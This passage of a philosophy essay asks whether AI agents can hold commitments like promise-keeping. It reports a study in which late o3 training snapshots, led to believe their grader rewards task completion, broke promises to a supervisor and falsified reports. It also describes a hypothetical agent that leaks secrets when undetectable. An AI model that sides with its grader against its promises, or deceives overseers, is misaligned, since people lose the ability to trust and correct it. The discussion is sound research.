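A person's life seems to matter more than their face in convincing others of their remorse. A paralysed woman who types with her eyes can convince her friends that she is sorry, probably because they know what she has been through and what the friendship means to her. The purchasing agent has no comparable life. It could admit a leak and warn the supplier, but it is hard to say what would go badly for it as a result of doing wrong. This is a good reason to hold the firm responsible, as Sparrow recommends. It is less clear that an agent must be capable of remorse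 to count "I promised" as a reason against leaking.

### How much pressure a commitment survives

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, looks for a test of commitment that doesn't require access to an agent's feelings or beliefs. Conforming to a norm isn't necessary for commitment, since people sometimes break norms they are committed to and accept criticism for it. It isn't sufficient either, because an agent may conform only while it is easy.

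Fleig-Goldstein thinks commitment requires *meta-reflection*, the capacity to keep doing as well as possible at something as one's limitations change, which may mean switching strategy. One can measure a commitment's strength by making the goal harder to achieve until the agent fails. For example, one vegan eats meat when a restaurant serves nothing else. Another holds out until she is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. All three are committed to veganism, but to different degrees.

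Not all commitments can be ranked by strength. Fleig-Goldstein calls one commitment stronger than another only if everything that defeats the first also defeats the second, and something else defeats the second too. So if one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to social awkwardness, neither has the stronger commitment, and the two aren't equally strong either.

The test can also distinguish a weak commitment from a commitment to a norm with exceptions. Suppose two vegans both eat meat on the island. One thinks this is wrong but can't resist, while the other thinks survival is a legitimate exception. Greater self-control would change only the first vegan's behaviour. Similarly, two agents might reveal a secret price during an emergency, one because it couldn't find another solution in time and the other because it thinks promises of secrecy don't cover emergencies. More time would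 change only what the first agent does.

Fleig-Goldstein finds limited commitments in language models. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 was 7, GPT-3 often agreed, but GPT-4 kept to the right answer. On this account, GPT-4 showed some commitment to the norms of arithmetic, because it usually deferred to users but did not when deferring would have led it into error.

The account's standard for having a commitment is low. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting if it went to find bread when it had none. Even someone who recycles only to win people's trust, and plans to deceive them later, has a limited commitment to recycling. By this standard, the purchasing agent that protects its discount has a limited commitment to keeping its promise, and that commitment fails when the chance of discovery falls below 50%.

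The test measures how far a commitment extends. It doesn't measure what the commitment depends on, though the cases where the commitment fails can be good evidence of that. If an agent stops keeping promises exactly when doing so no longer benefits it, it was probably keeping them for the benefit. A test that varied only an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the pumps, would show only that the agent behaves consistently when nothing tempts it.

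### From means to end

An agent that starts out keeping promises for gain may later keep them for another reason. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), compares virtue with money. People first want money for what it will buy, but some come to want it for itself. Mill thinks people can come to love virtue in the same way. A child might tell the truth because her parents praise honesty and punish lying, and grow up to care about honesty even where nobody will do either. Podschwadek suggests that artificial agents might develop similarly, at first following rules because other people demand it and might impose sanctions, and later treating the rules as reasons in themselves.

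If that happens, gain explains how the agent came to treat the norm as binding, but it is no longer the agent's reason for keeping it. This differs from following a rule because calculating each case takes too much effort or is unreliable. The grown-up child may be able to calculate accurately when a lie would benefit her and still not want to tell it.

It is hard to start treating a norm as binding just by deciding to, as Kavka's toxin puzzle suggests, but there are indirect ways. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to act as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until they came to believe. If trustworthy agents get better prices, a firm can try something similar by rewarding its purchasing agent during training for keeping promises.

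Reinforcement learning has a mechanism a little like Mill's. Many reinforcement learning systems learn to assign value to situations that regularly lead to a reward. If keeping promises regularly leads to discounts, the system may come to assign value to it before any discount arrives. But this value is only a prediction of reward, and the system will usually learn to lower it if the discounts stop, so the system is closer to a shopkeeper who is honest because it is good for business than to someone who loves honesty.

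An agent that had promise-keeping as an end would at least have to keep promises when it knew no reward would follow. That wouldn't be enough, because a habit can also outlast its rewards. An agent with this end would also look for new ways to keep its promises. It might notice that a hint would give the price away, for example, or remind its other copies that the price is secret. It would also understand when a promise no longer applied. If the first supplier said it no longer minded who knew the price, an agent that cared about the promise would feel free to use the information, whereas one acting from habit might go on hiding it.

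The new end would also have to survive further training. If the firm later rewarded the agent only for savings, the agent might lose its concern for promises, much as an honest recruit may become dishonest after years in a corrupt office.

A more basic problem is that training rewards what a system does, whatever its reasons. Suppose one agent values honesty and another is honest only because it has worked out that its trainers reward honesty. As long as the trainers do reward it, both agents may behave identically and earn the same rewards. The trainers then can't tell from the scores which kind of agent they have produced.

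### Testing what a system keeps a norm for

An agent that conforms to a norm without treating it as binding may stop conforming if the right condition changes. The table describes four agents that all currently keep the first supplier's price secret. Each column changes one condition and keeps the others the same. A *grader* is the process that scores a model's output, for example during training.

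| Why the agent keeps quiet | No supplier could trace a leak | The agent believes its grader rewards savings above all | The supplier releases it from the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| To protect the discount | Leaks | Keeps quiet | Uses the price |
| To please its grader | Keeps quiet if the grader rewards secrecy | Leaks | Does what the grader rewards |
| From habit | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet |
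| Because it promised | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Uses the price |

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran an experiment like the one in the third column on real models. They tested whether a model does what its users and developers intend or what it believes its grader rewards. These usually coincide, so the researchers had to give the model beliefs under which the two conflicted.

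Stating the grader's preferences in a model's instructions doesn't work well, because a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the model on thousands of AI-generated documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as established facts. The documents never showed AI systems acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't copy that behaviour from them.

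The researchers trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one kind of behaviour and another authority, such as the users, prefers its opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. A model that learned only that its grader likes double quotation marks in code might use them because it assumed that users like them too. Also teaching it that users prefer single ones rules out that innocent explanation.

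If R(G, U) is how often a copy shows a certain behaviour when the grader prefers G and the users prefer U, the basic measure for a behaviour *f* is

R(*f*, not *f*) − R(not *f*, *f*).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, though it often failed for the model trained to please users. They also tried it on a model Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, this model shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

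They then tested snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On trivial matters of coding style, later snapshots tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

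| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late snapshot mentioned that leadership condemns broken commitments and considered how the grader would score the task. It then wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and broke the promise.

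The late snapshot's 9% is the best result in the table, but it comes from the condition in which the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested only that condition would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy. The model had made the supervisor the same promise in both conditions, and it would have kept the promise in both if it had treated it as binding.

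The evidence is limited because it comes from one training run and short coding tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The early snapshot broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty so much. The differences between copies are therefore more informative than the individual percentages.

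The experiment also can't show why the late snapshot follows its grader. The snapshot might seek approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid modification so that it can pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues call both *reward-seeking*. In the first case, training may have led the snapshot to value the score more than the honesty that the score can reward, much as Mill's miser values money more than what it can buy.

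### Moral reasoning in a separate part

Another approach separates moral reasoning from the part of a system that pursues its goals, so that good conduct doesn't depend on what that part values. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* proposes a design with three parts. A moral module uses explicit rules to work out which kinds of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which can contain almost any existing AI agent, picks whichever permissible action best serves its goal. A guard blocks the chosen action if it isn't permissible. Two proof-of-concept versions exist, but the researchers are still developing the full system and haven't evaluated it.

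A moral advisor, such as a committee of experts, can correct the rules. In one example, an AI therapist has a rule to protect private data. When a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves, the therapist does nothing because the rule prevents it from revealing where the patient is. The advisor objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the moral module adds a rule that takes priority over privacy.

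If the purchasing agent's rule against leaking secrets it has promised to keep were in a moral module, the module would forbid a leak even when nobody could discover it. That is an advantage over an agent that decides whether to keep a promise by how likely it is to be caught breaking it.

But the moral module, which reasons from the promise, doesn't act. The decision-making module does, and its only goal is to get cheap pumps, so the promise is just an obstacle to it. If it could get a hint about the price past the guard, that goal would give it a reason to try.

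The decision-making module also makes some of the moral decisions. In a later version of the therapy example, the patient asks the therapist not to intervene. The rule about reporting harm then conflicts with a rule about following the patient's wishes, and neither has priority. The moral module passes on both options as permissible, and the decision-making module chooses between them. The choice may depend on how serious the danger is, but it may also depend on which option helps the agent's goal. Suppose the purchasing agent had promised a supplier not to mention a faulty seal, and another buyer asked whether the pumps were safe. If neither the secrecy rule nor the safety rule had priority, the agent could give whichever answer got it cheaper pumps.

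GRACE can contain an existing agent without modifying it, so if the firm removed the moral module and the guard, it would have the same buyer as before, with the same reasons to leak. This differs from the way a person might be divided. Plato thought the soul had parts, and a person's honesty is still hers if her appetites had nothing to do with it, but nobody can remove her conscience and leave the rest of her unchanged.

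GRACE also has no clear equivalent of the belief that Podschwadek's robot needs, which is that its moral rules deserve acceptance. The agent inside may be able to challenge a rule, but the advisor makes the final decision. The researchers don't need to claim that GRACE has such a belief, because they treat the system only *as if* it were a moral agent. A purchasing agent built this way would keep its promise because of a rule about promises, not because of the discount. That brings it closer to treating the promise as binding than Kant's shopkeeper is to acting from duty. But no part of it would both accept the promise as a reason and act on that reason.
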